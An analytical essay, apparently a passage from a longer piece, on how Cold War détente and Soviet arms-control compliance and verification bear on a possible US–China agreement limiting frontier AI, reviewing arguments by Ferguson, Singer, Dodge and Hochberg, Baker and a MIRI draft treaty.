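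One of Ferguson's main reasons is that Xi might reasonably expect an American cyberattack before China catches up, and might respond by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, where nearly all the most advanced chips are made. He also thinks the United States can't afford an uncontrolled race, because it spends more on interest than on defence.

Ferguson admits that the nuclear record is awkward for his argument. Soviet leaders would not discuss limits on their forces until they had caught up, but he thinks China should talk now "precisely because it is behind" and therefore vulnerable. But the Soviet Union was behind and vulnerable in the 1950s, and China was even more so in 1963, and both reacted by building weapons. China Books Review's *Before parity* (2026) also describes a brief opportunity before China catches up, but recommends that the United States use it to shape norms, a more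 modest aim than arms control.

Ferguson had defended Kissinger's policy in a 2024 essay, which is online as the Hoover Institution's *Things Not Foreseen at Paris*. It described détente as a mixture of engagement and containment. Ferguson worried then that Joe Biden was neglecting deterrence, and he imagined a second détente made up of many slow negotiations on subjects including trade, climate, space and AI. By 2026 he had put an AI agreement at the centre and was more worried about American recklessness than American weakness.

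By contrast, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, rejects détente, at least in name. His *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) says a grand bargain leading to "a broad détente" in AI competition is "neither realistic nor desirable". He also rejects "chips for safety", in which Washington would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. But he favours talks, and thinks they have a better chance than in 2024 because Chinese laboratories have begun to test for extreme risks themselves. He would start with how to test models, for example by comparing ways to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave. Each side would withhold details that could reveal secrets or help someone build a weapon.

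Singer seems to use "détente" to mean easing the competition itself, which Kissinger never promised. Kissinger described détente, in a passage quoted in Ferguson's 2024 essay, as "both deterrence and coexistence, both containment and an effort to relax tensions". Narrow talks between governments that keep competing would fit that description quite well. The real difference between them is over whether to trade concessions in one area for good behaviour in another.

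### Principles, linkage and trade

Three days after signing the SALT agreements, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations, a short political declaration. They promised to conduct relations on the basis of "peaceful coexistence" and accepted the principle of equality. They also agreed that "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage at the expense of the other, directly or indirectly" were inconsistent with these aims. The declaration didn't define "unilateral advantage" or provide a way to settle complaints.

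Brezhnev valued the document highly because it recognised the Soviet Union as an equal, while Kissinger treated it more as an aspiration. They also understood "peaceful coexistence" differently. In Soviet doctrine it meant avoiding war between states while continuing to support revolutionary movements, and Moscow said publicly in 1975 that détente did not rule out such support. Americans who felt deceived over Angola had missed or ignored this fairly open statement of policy.

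Kissinger's main tool was linkage, under which progress on one issue depended on the rival's conduct in another. In 1969, Nixon held back the start of SALT partly in the hope that Moscow would press North Vietnam to make peace. Moscow had less influence in Hanoi than he supposed and didn't want to use it. In May 1972, Nixon mined North Vietnam's main harbour two weeks before he was due in Moscow. Brezhnev refused to link the summit to the war and received him anyway, getting the agreements he wanted to the detriment of his North Vietnamese ally.

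Trade was supposed to give Moscow a lasting reason for restraint. The two governments signed a trade agreement in October 1972, under which the Soviet Union would pay off wartime debts and the United States would charge normal tariffs on Soviet goods. Because Congress had to approve the tariffs, Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik were able to add an amendment that denied normal tariffs and government credit to communist countries that restricted emigration. Jackson was thinking mainly of Soviet Jews. Gerald Ford signed the amendment into law on 3 January 1975, and within two weeks Moscow had repudiated the trade agreement. Another amendment had capped new credits at $300 million over four years, so Soviet leaders would have gained very little by publicly giving way on emigration.

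In a 2024 essay, Ferguson blames Jackson for the drop in Soviet Jewish emigration after Congress applied pressure. Emigration had risen while Kissinger handled the issue quietly. It fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, but then climbed to a record of about 51,000 in 1979, with Jackson's amendment still in force. Brezhnev wanted SALT II and better trade terms that year. Moscow probably let more people leave when it hoped for a general improvement in relations, so neither Kissinger's discretion nor Jackson's law explains the whole pattern.

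In AI diplomacy, Beijing has practised linkage more openly than Washington. *MAD problem* (2026), an article in The Economist, cites people familiar with the 2024 Geneva talks who said Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips. American diplomats told the magazine that China had also ended climate discussions in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The "chips for safety" trade that Singer rejects is a Chinese linkage.

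Washington might still prefer to use chips as an incentive, as Kissinger used trade, but that depends on China wanting them. Kevin Xu, a technology investor who visited Chinese laboratories shortly before the Beijing summit, told ChinaTalk that every laboratory complained about a shortage of computing power. Yet the government was turning away H200 chips that Washington had already licensed, preferring to direct orders to Huawei. Researchers at Fudan University add that the American conditions, which sent the chips through the United States for testing, had increased Chinese fears of tampering. Soviet leaders turned down a trade deal in 1975 because of its conditions, and Beijing seems to have made a similar calculation.

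Défenders of détente especially like to claim the Helsinki Final Act as a success. The United States, Canada and 33 European states, including the Soviet Union, signed it on 1 August 1975, accepting Europe's existing borders and committing themselves to respect human rights. Conservatives called it a surrender of Eastern Europe. Soviet and East European dissidents soon cited its human rights clauses against their own governments, starting with a monitoring group in Moscow in 1976. Ferguson is right that this weakened communist rule, but he gives Kissinger too much of the credit. West European governments had insisted on the human rights language, while Kissinger told Ford in 1974 that Washington had never wanted the conference that produced the act.

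### From the Middle East to Afghanistan

The limits of the Basic Principles became clear within 18 months. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and both superpowers airlifted weapons to their allies. When Brezhnev threatened to send Soviet troops to enforce a ceasefire, the United States put its forces on worldwide alert. Kissinger then spent two years brokering agreements that drew Egypt away from Moscow and largely kept the Soviets out of the negotiations, which gave the United States a unilateral advantage in the ordinary sense of the term.

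Angola became the conservatives' main evidence against détente. Portugal gave up the colony in November 1975, and three armed movements fought to replace it. The United States secretly funded two of them, South Africa invaded to help the same side, and Cuban troops with Soviet weapons won the war for the third. Congress cut off American funding that December. Kissinger believed Moscow had sent the Cubans, and he tried to hold Brezhnev to account. But Piero Gleijeses, who worked in the Cuban archives for *Conflicting Missions* (2002), found that Fidel Castro had sent the troops without asking the Soviets first, although Moscow soon supported the operation.

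In July 1977 Somalia, then a Soviet ally, invaded the Ogaden region of Ethiopia. The Soviet Union switched sides and flew in weapons, Cuba sent troops, and Ethiopia won by the following March. Jimmy Carter's advisers argued over linkage, meaning whether to tie the SALT arms talks to Soviet conduct in Africa. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wanted to keep them separate because he thought a limit on missiles served American interests whatever happened in the Ogaden. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought the Senate and the public would link the two anyway, and he later blamed the Ogaden conflict for SALT's failure.

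Détente was already failing when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Ford had stopped using the word in his campaign in March 1976, and the NATO missile decision came two weeks before the invasion. The invasion ended what was left of détente between the United States and the Soviet Union, and Carter responded by stopping most grain sales and leading a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. Détente lasted longer in Europe, where West Germany went on trading with the Soviet Union and argued with Ronald Reagan over a gas pipeline in 1982.

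On the ChinaTalk podcast, Sergey Radchenko, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, concluded from these events that Nixon and Brezhnev got on very well but that it made little difference, because strategic rivals hurt each other when they get the chance. He thought détente was stable for only a couple of years. His argument is a reason to doubt that rapport between Trump and Xi would settle much, although Reagan and Gorbachev later got further.

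### Who got the better of it?

Raymond Garthoff, a former SALT delegate, saw détente in his standard history, *Détente and Confrontation* (1985), as competition that the American and Soviet governments both tried to manage, each with a different idea of where it was heading. American leaders hoped to draw a rising Soviet Union into a settled order, while Soviet leaders hoped to help the United States adjust to losing its superiority. The two governments had not agreed on what competition was allowed, and each noticed the other's gains more than its own.

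Conservative critics thought the United States had given too much away. Reagan compared détente to the relationship a farmer has with his turkey until Thanksgiving, and at his first press conference as president he called it a "one-way street". Ferguson recalled that remark in The Free Press in May 2026 and found it odd that the idea of détente should make a comeback under Trump. The critics had a reasonable argument about Angola and the Soviet missile buildup, but they rarely counted Soviet setbacks in Egypt, or in Chile, where a coup in 1973 removed a government friendly to Moscow. They judged Soviet intentions more accurately than they judged détente's results. A 1971 report to the Politburo, quoted in Ferguson's 2024 essay, recommended using Washington's interest in negotiations to advance Soviet aims.

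Ferguson answers the critics by saying that détente worked, because it bought time for the American economy to recover and avoided a world war. The economic claim is plausible, but the claim about war is hard to test, since the two countries also avoided a world war before and after détente. He also gives the United States a five-to-one advantage in submarine-launched missiles in 1977, but the Soviet Union had more of those missiles by then. The ratio is roughly right only for the warheads the missiles carried.

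Jeremi Suri argues in *Power and Protest* (2003) that the protests of the late 1960s, from Berkeley to Prague, frightened leaders on both sides, who cooperated abroad partly to restore their authority at home. On this reading, détente was a conservative bargain between governments that left dissidents and small countries worse off. Suri includes Mao Zedong among these leaders because the Cultural Revolution had brought China close to chaos.

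Garthoff's account explains the most because it makes sense of both the agreements and the quarrels. Suri adds a point that diplomatic histories tend to miss, and it is relevant to Ferguson's proposal. Ferguson discusses the American public's growing hostility to AI at length, then proposes that two governments restrict who may use it. This resembles what critics of Kissinger's détente objected to. The arrangement may be sensible if the models are as dangerous as Ferguson believes, but other countries would have little say in it.

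### China as the third side

China's experience of superpower arms control began badly. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised to help China build an atomic bomb and to supply a sample weapon. In June 1959 it withheld the sample, citing its talks with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban.

In July 1963, Washington, London and Moscow agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which are the easiest kinds for a country new to testing. Beijing called the ban "a big fraud" and said its real purpose was to keep threatened countries, including China, from defending themselves. The statement was propaganda but partly right, because John F. Kennedy used the Moscow talks to sound out Nikita Khrushchev about stopping the Chinese bomb.

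The next threat to China came from the Soviet Union. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, and in August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. China's leaders took the danger so seriously that they left Beijing in October and put their forces on alert. In 1970 the Soviet delegation at SALT suggested that the superpowers act together against any third country that provoked a nuclear war. Kissinger understood this to mean China, and Nixon rejected the proposal.

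Nixon then used China to put pressure on the Soviet Union. The Soviets had been putting off a summit for months when he announced, on 15 July 1971, that he would visit Beijing. They invited him to a summit within four weeks. Fear of an American partnership with China was clearly one reason Brezhnev wanted détente, and he resented any sign of such a partnership. Radchenko told ChinaTalk that when Nixon said in a 1972 toast in China that the future of the world was in American and Chinese hands, Brezhnev complained to Kissinger that it was supposed to be in American and Soviet hands.

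Ferguson's 2024 essay arguing for a new détente mentions Kissinger's understanding with Beijing over Taiwan, but not how Nixon used the opening to China to put pressure on Moscow. In the 1970s, about a million troops gave the Soviet Union reason to fear China. No third power today gives Washington comparable leverage over Beijing.

Mao welcomed Nixon but disliked détente, because he feared that if the Americans settled their differences with Moscow, Soviet forces would be free to turn east. In October 1975 he accused Kissinger of "leaping to Moscow by way of our shoulders". The next year Beijing invited James Schlesinger, a prominent critic of détente whom Ford had dismissed as defence secretary. Chinese officials spent much of the decade warning visiting Westerners against appeasing the Soviet Union, a view they shared with Reagan and Jackson.

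China benefited from the INF Treaty, which it never signed. Gorbachev at first wanted to keep 100 SS-20 warheads in Soviet Asia, within range of China and Japan, but in July 1987 he agreed to scrap those as well. The treaty also stopped the United States from building ground-launched missiles of the same range, while China built hundreds. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had joined it.

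Tong Zhao, an arms-control specialist then in Beijing, made the same point from the Chinese side in *Why China Is Worried About the End of the INF Treaty* (2018). He wrote that earlier agreements had constrained Washington and Moscow and left China free to build. He thought that period was ending, since American officials were citing Chinese missiles as a reason to leave the treaty. He urged Beijing to consider whether cooperative arms control would serve it better than accumulating weapons. China could not stay outside an AI agreement as it stayed outside the INF Treaty in 1987, because it would be one of the two main parties. According to *MAD problem*, the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the world's frontier computing power.

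### What Chinese strategists took from it

Zhao reported that many Chinese strategists regard arms control as "a game of power politics". He often heard in Beijing that the great powers only pay lip service to their agreements and secretly prepare a way out. China has also declined to join nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, and because it says those two countries have a special responsibility to go first. This argument, which *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control* (Panda, 2020) sets out in an interview with Zhao, is close to the Soviet position of the early 1960s.

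The objection is stronger for AI because China is behind. In *MAD problem*, Zhao says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a country that has better technology. The article connects this with the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century, in which foreign powers used their military advantage to take Hong Kong, open Chinese ports and exempt their citizens from Chinese law. Officials who learned that history at school are wary of a deal that might slow China's development or keep it in second place.

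Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (2026) reports that some Chinese observers think Washington asks for guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure and restrictions when its lead is large. The nuclear record only partly supports this view. Washington was well ahead when it proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946 and the missile freeze in 1964. But both proposals would have preserved much of its advantage, which fits the deeper complaint that American proposals protect the American lead.

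Chris McGuire, who thinks China will accept limits only after losing the race, writes that leading strategists in the Chinese military describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. He says they also believe that Soviet concessions helped bring about Soviet decline (McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*). Czin told ChinaTalk that Beijing views such talks as a trap for the same reason. The reply Mark Beall got in Beijing about the fate of the Soviet Union suggests that people outside the military share this idea.

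The Chinese reading is weak as history. The Soviet Union still had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads when it dissolved, and it fell apart because of a failing economy, national movements in its republics and a split among its leaders. Xi himself explained the collapse differently in a 2012 speech to officials, which later leaked, blaming the Soviet party's loss of belief and its loss of control over the army. Still, Gorbachev's arms agreements were part of a wider reform programme that helped end the Soviet state, and a Chinese official could reasonably decline to separate the agreements from the reforms.

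McGuire adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which he thinks gave American and Soviet leaders a visceral sense of responsibility. A speaker in The Wire China attributed a similar belief to Biden officials, who said China had "no muscle memory" of such a crisis, but when he visited, he found that people there did care about safety. The claim leaves out 1969, when China's leaders fled their capital for fear of a nuclear attack. But the lesson they drew was to disperse their forces and approach the United States. McGuire also says that US–Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing before the Cuban crisis, though both countries signed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned nuclear explosions on the continent.

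Zhao's account of Chinese distrust describes a strong tendency, but it has at least one important exception. In 1996 China accepted a limit while behind when it signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests. It had carried out 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. The treaty has never entered into force, and Beijing hasn't ratified it, but signing probably held back China's weapons development more than America's. In *Social States* (2008), Alastair Iain Johnston attributes much of the decision to China's concern for its image abroad, since Beijing did not want to be the state that blocked a popular agreement.

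### Offering the precedent to Beijing

Some Chinese writers use the US–Soviet record themselves. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi Haotian (2026) of Peking University recommends drawing on the experience of US–Soviet hotlines and nuclear agreements. He wants regular channels on military AI and possibly a code of conduct, but he borrows selectively and proposes no ceiling on what either country may build. In *View From Beijing*, Zhao (2020) similarly argued that engaging China on nuclear weapons would probably require confidence-building measures.

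Other signs are mildly encouraging. The newsletter AI Safety in China found the country's policy community apparently open to dialogue on the dangers of advanced AI. It quoted the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, saying the two sides should "check brakes before setting off". When Radchenko raised nuclear proliferation with experts in Beijing, they told him they could not discuss it but could talk about regulating AI. Official distrust of nuclear arms control may not extend entirely to AI, at least while the talks don't threaten China's chances of catching up. McGuire expects the same distrust to apply to AI as soon as the talks threaten those chances.

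Differing views of trust are another difficulty. According to an essay in China-US Focus, Western governments tend to think rules and transparency build trust, whereas China more often treats trust as a condition for cooperation. An American who cites SALT as proof that rivals can cooperate without trust may therefore not be addressing Chinese officials' concerns. The essay adds that AI's unpredictability is beginning to change this thinking.

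Ferguson's defence of détente would be especially unpersuasive in Beijing. In 2024 he praised it for giving the Soviets "the rope with which to hang themselves", and for a human rights agreement that undermined communist governments. These arguments might well persuade a Republican senator, but some Chinese leaders may already suspect that arms control helped to destroy the Soviet Union, and hearing this from an American historian who recommends the policy would confirm their suspicion.

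Brezhnev signed because he was offered equality, which is probably the part of détente that would appeal most to Xi. At the May summit, Xi told Trump that the two countries should be "partners, not rivals" and asked for a new kind of relationship between major powers. Beall, writing in Townhall, called that a false choice. He proposed a "competition floor", above which the United States would compete without restraint and tighten its export controls, and below which the two governments would coordinate on the misuse of AI and on systems that escape control. Xi's request resembles the Basic Principles of 1972, and Beall's proposal is close to how both superpowers behaved after signing them. If Washington promised Beijing equality while trying to stay permanently ahead in AI, the two governments would soon argue about what counts as a unilateral advantage.

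## What does Soviet cheating show about an AI agreement with China?

Some American strategists think the limits in a US–China AI agreement would hardly matter, because China would break them. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg make this argument especially bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect American law to make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party makes sure that China does not. They say the same thing happened with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet Union under its nuclear agreements.

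### Why opponents expect China to cheat

According to Dodge and Hochberg, China wants limits on AI partly because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They say China would cheat after signing and inspectors wouldn't catch it, because the same AI model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any visible change to the hardware. They conclude that Washington should reject AI arms control, keep chips and chipmaking tools from China, and build AI as fast as it can.

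The Soviet record bears on two of this argument's claims, that a dictatorship will cheat on arms control and that a democracy will keep the rules anyway. It can't settle what China wants today or what an inspector could see in a data centre. Dodge and Hochberg give little evidence for either claim. They don't name any agreement that Moscow broke, and their only footnote on the Soviet record cites a State Department report of April 2025 for examples of Russian violations. For China, they cite its behaviour under trade agreements.

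Versailles fits Dodge and Hochberg's argument badly. The treaty's arms limits applied to Germany and not to Britain or France, so they didn't hold back a law-abiding rival. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say the other signatories knew Germany was breaking the rules and lacked the will to respond. Allied inspectors worked inside Germany until early 1927, and most of the rearmament came after they left. Versailles is a good warning about enforcement, but it doesn't show that a dictatorship can hide what it is doing.

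The evidence about American institutions is better than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a looser reading of the ABM Treaty that would have allowed it to test space-based weapons. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and argued that the Senate had approved a stricter treaty, and Congress refused to fund tests that the stricter reading prohibited. The Soviet legislature of the time could not have restrained the General Staff in this way. But American law bound the government only while the treaty lasted. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and Donald Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019, each on six months' notice and without a vote in Congress.

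### Germ weapons under a treaty without inspectors

Dodge and Hochberg leave out the worst Soviet violation, which was of the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the convention on 10 April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but provides for no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

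Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme soon after they signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. From about 1973 an organisation called Biopreparat developed the weapons under cover of civilian medical and agricultural research, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the US government asked about the outbreak, the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. The West learned the scale of the programme only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

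This is strong evidence for the opponents. The Soviet government signed a treaty, broke it on an enormous scale and hid most of the violation for 17 years, while the United States complied. But Richard Nixon had already ended the US programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for germ weapons, so the treaty didn't cause the American restraint. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind when he toured their disused sites in December 1991.

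Inspections might not have exposed the programme. When American and British experts visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts obstructed them and offered innocent explanations for suspicious equipment. The equipment was hard to judge because the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. Dodge and Hochberg make a similar point about AI models, so biological weapons would have suited their technical argument far better than missiles do.

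### The Krasnoyarsk radar and the Geneva commission

The ABM Treaty restricted large radars as well as interceptors, because such a radar takes years to build and could guide a nationwide defence. Each country could put new early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites photographed one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia and facing north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft. In October 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and the government dismantled it before it became operational.

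Aleksandr Savelyev and Nikolai Detinov, two former Soviet officials, write in *The Big Five* (1995) that Soviet leaders chose the site because a legal location farther north would have cost much more to build on. So the leaders broke a treaty to save money, even though American satellites were bound to see the site. The satellites did see it, but Moscow still took six years to admit the violation. Moscow also complained about new American radars in Greenland and England, which Washington defended as upgrades of old ones.

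The two governments could discuss such complaints in the Standing Consultative Commission, which they agreed to set up in 1972 and whose members met privately in Geneva. It settled several disputes in the 1970s. When American satellites spotted what looked like extra missile silos in 1973, the Soviets said they were launch-control posts, and later evidence confirmed this. The Soviets complained that shelters over American silos blocked their satellites' view, and the United States made the shelters smaller. In 1976 the Soviets admitted they were late in dismantling dozens of old launchers, and they caught up within months.

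Some charges of cheating came from gaps in the text. The SALT I Interim Agreement stopped either side from replacing light missiles with heavy ones but didn't define "heavy." Washington announced its own definition, which Moscow refused to accept. When a new Soviet missile, the SS-19, exceeded Washington's limit, critics there called it a violation. SALT II allowed one new type of missile, and Washington charged that the Soviet SS-25 was a second. Moscow called it an update of an older missile. Washington also charged that Soviet engineers were encoding the radio signals from missile tests to hide the results.

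Washington also accused Moscow of breaking a limit that Moscow was probably keeping. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration said that some Soviet tests had probably exceeded this. American officials estimated the explosions' size from seismic waves. Rock under the Soviet test site carried those waves more efficiently than rock in Nevada, so the same explosion looked larger. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. Weak verification had helped create an accusation that was probably false, a risk that people worried about cheating seldom consider.

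### The INF Treaty with and without inspectors

Gorbachev accepted inspectors in the INF Treaty of 1987. The Soviet Union had to scrap the SS-20 but could keep the longer-range SS-25, and their first stages looked alike from the outside. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) explains. The readings differed because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. Americans also monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

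The inspections found no secret force of banned missiles. The one serious dispute began in 1990, when Washington learned that Moscow had given some Oka missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before signing the treaty and had not mentioned them in the talks. By then the two countries had destroyed most of the missiles the treaty covered.

The treaty provided for only 13 years of inspections, which ended in May 2001. Russia developed its illegal missile, the 9M729, after that, and American officials date the first tests to 2008. According to a 2018 account by Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, Russia first tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested it from a mobile launcher at shorter range. Neither kind of test looked illegal until American analysts connected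 the two.

Barack Obama's administration publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014. Russia denied the charge and made its own, mainly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. Washington rejected this, but 16 days after leaving the treaty in August 2019, it test-fired a cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of its disputed missiles about five years after the first American accusation.

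Russia could have left the treaty openly, and its officials had raised the idea with American counterparts in the mid-2000s. It apparently preferred to stay in and cheat, since leaving would have hurt it politically in Europe. This supports Dodge and Hochberg's view of how an authoritarian government behaves when a treaty no longer suits it.

### Did violations follow weak verification?

| Agreement and period | Inspectors on site | Serious Soviet or Russian violation |
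|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, from 1972 | No | Secret weapons programme |
| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | No | Krasnoyarsk radar |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972–77 | No | Late dismantling, soon corrected |
| SALT II, 1979–86, unratified | No | Disputed charges over the SS-25 and coded signals |
| INF Treaty, 1988–2001 | Yes | None proven, one dispute over Oka missiles |
| INF Treaty, 2001–19 | No | 9M729 missile |
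| START I, 1994–2009 | Yes | None proven, minor disputes over procedure |
| New START, 2011–20 | Yes | None |
| New START, 2020–26 | No | Refusal of inspections, then of data |

Every serious proven violation in the table happened when no foreign inspectors were on site. Dodge and Hochberg call the Soviet and Russian record "extremely poor" without discussing the agreements that held. START I, signed in 1991, was the first treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, and both countries got down to its ceiling of 6,000 warheads by December 2001. Washington found Russia in compliance with its successor, New START, every year until inspections stopped.

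The pattern doesn't prove that inspectors prevented cheating. Gorbachev accepted them when he wanted better relations with Washington and had good reasons to comply anyway. Russia in the 1990s was too poor to keep all its missiles, so the START ceilings barely constrained it. Vladimir Putin refused to let inspectors return in 2022, during his war in Ukraine. Inspections stopped and compliance worsened partly for the same political reasons. Syria is a clear counterexample from outside the Soviet record. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and let international inspectors oversee the destruction of its declared stocks, but its forces used sarin again in 2017.

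Paul Nitze, who had negotiated over the same missiles in Geneva, told senators during the 1988 INF debate that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit. By that standard, verification of the INF Treaty was probably effective even at the end, since fewer than 100 missiles didn't change the nuclear balance, but the Biological Weapons Convention failed badly.

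An AI agreement might have to pass the same test much faster. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Washington took about five years to accuse Russia over the 9M729. If a secret AI project could overturn the balance within a year, as some strategists believe, detection that slow would come too late. Dodge and Hochberg would have a stronger case if they argued from slow detection instead of Soviet character.

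The Soviet record is indirect evidence about China, which has its own arms-control record. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for enriching uranium, although China had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. After American protests, China promised in 1996 not to help foreign nuclear facilities that lacked international safeguards. China also declared its former chemical weapons plants and has regularly let international inspectors into its chemical industry. This mixed record is better evidence about China than the history of the Treaty of Versailles.

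### What supporters take from the same treaties

Baker did his study at Stanford while working as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team. He compares the strongest nuclear verification systems, which cover long-range and medium-range missiles, proliferation, and nuclear tests. None has had a known major failure. Across the INF Treaty, START I and New START, he finds only one government allegation of a serious secret violation, which concerned the 9M729 missile.

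He acknowledges that some verification systems were weaker. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not building them, at first concentrated on the facilities that governments declared. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret ones. Iraq did some of its weapons work in buildings next to sites that inspectors visited, and the agency learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then negotiated stronger powers for the agency. Even so, in three of the four countries where it investigated secret facilities, it acted mainly on tips from intelligence services.

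Baker suggests limiting large AI training runs by tracking specialised chips. Governments would record where the chips are, and mechanisms built into them would help show how they were being used. He thinks that if engineers develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments start with a limited system that they can expand, the main obstacles would be no worse than ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. He doesn't say that such a system exists. His estimate that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones, or less, is admittedly rough.

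This partly answers the objection that nobody can see what an AI model will do. Help Net Security is right that a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, give off nothing like the neutrons from a warhead. But under a limit on training, inspectors would check how much computing power a developer had used, which is hard but closer to counting missiles than to predicting a model's behaviour. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing power is not open to inspection, yet they want Washington to control chips already in circulation and Chinese access to them through cloud services, which would need much of the same tracking.

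Baker's reading of the record is too reassuring in two places. He describes the accusations made under the older treaties as ambiguous, but the Soviet government admitted the Krasnoyarsk violation. He also credits the INF Treaty with strong verification when the 9M729 appeared, though its inspections had ended years earlier. Baker leaves out the largest case of cheating, the Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. That is reasonable for a study of nuclear verification, but someone who reads only Baker could conclude that Moscow hardly ever cheated.

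He warns that an empty record can mislead, since the public would not know about a well-kept secret. For example, the agency's stronger powers have hardly been tested against a hidden weapons programme.

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a full draft treaty. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, slightly below the level used for leading models in 2025. Runs above a hundredth of that limit would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, governments would have to move all but the smallest groups of AI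 chips into declared facilities.

Scher and colleagues list precedents article by article. They cite the Threshold Test Ban for a numerical cap, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 for inventories and limits below current levels, and START I for data exchanges and on-site inspections. They also cite the INF Treaty for round-the-clock monitoring and the Chemical Weapons Convention for challenge inspections, in which a country demands to see a suspicious site. They are more careful than most writers on either side about what history can prove, saying that precedent shows a measure can be carried out, "not that it will be effective".

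Even with that caution, papers should say how some of the precedents fared. The Threshold Test Ban led to a decade of mistaken suspicion. The Washington treaty had no inspectors, and Italy and Japan built cruisers well over its limit of 10,000 tons. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member asked for a challenge inspection, despite frequent accusations. Governments may have feared that an inspection would find nothing and clear the accused, or that others would demand one in return.

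The draft also goes further than its precedents. Scher and colleagues note that the Americans at Votkinsk could weigh and scan vehicles leaving the factory but could not go inside. They think monitoring from outside would not be enough for AI, and developers would have to show inspectors their training code and data. Either Washington or Beijing could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system, so a dispute as serious as Krasnoyarsk could end in the same deadlock.

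Finke examines how such an agreement would end. He finds that none of the older treaties he surveys, including START I, the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once its purpose has been met. They mainly say how a single country may leave. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when to relax the limits, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the fastest data-centre builds, which took about four months.

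The old exit clauses gave countries a legal way out when a treaty stopped suiting them, and the United States used them. The clauses didn't prevent cheating: Russia had the same right to leave the INF Treaty but violated it instead. A short notice period might reduce the temptation to cheat, but it would also give the other side less time to catch up, and four months is more than half of the American lead Finke assumes.

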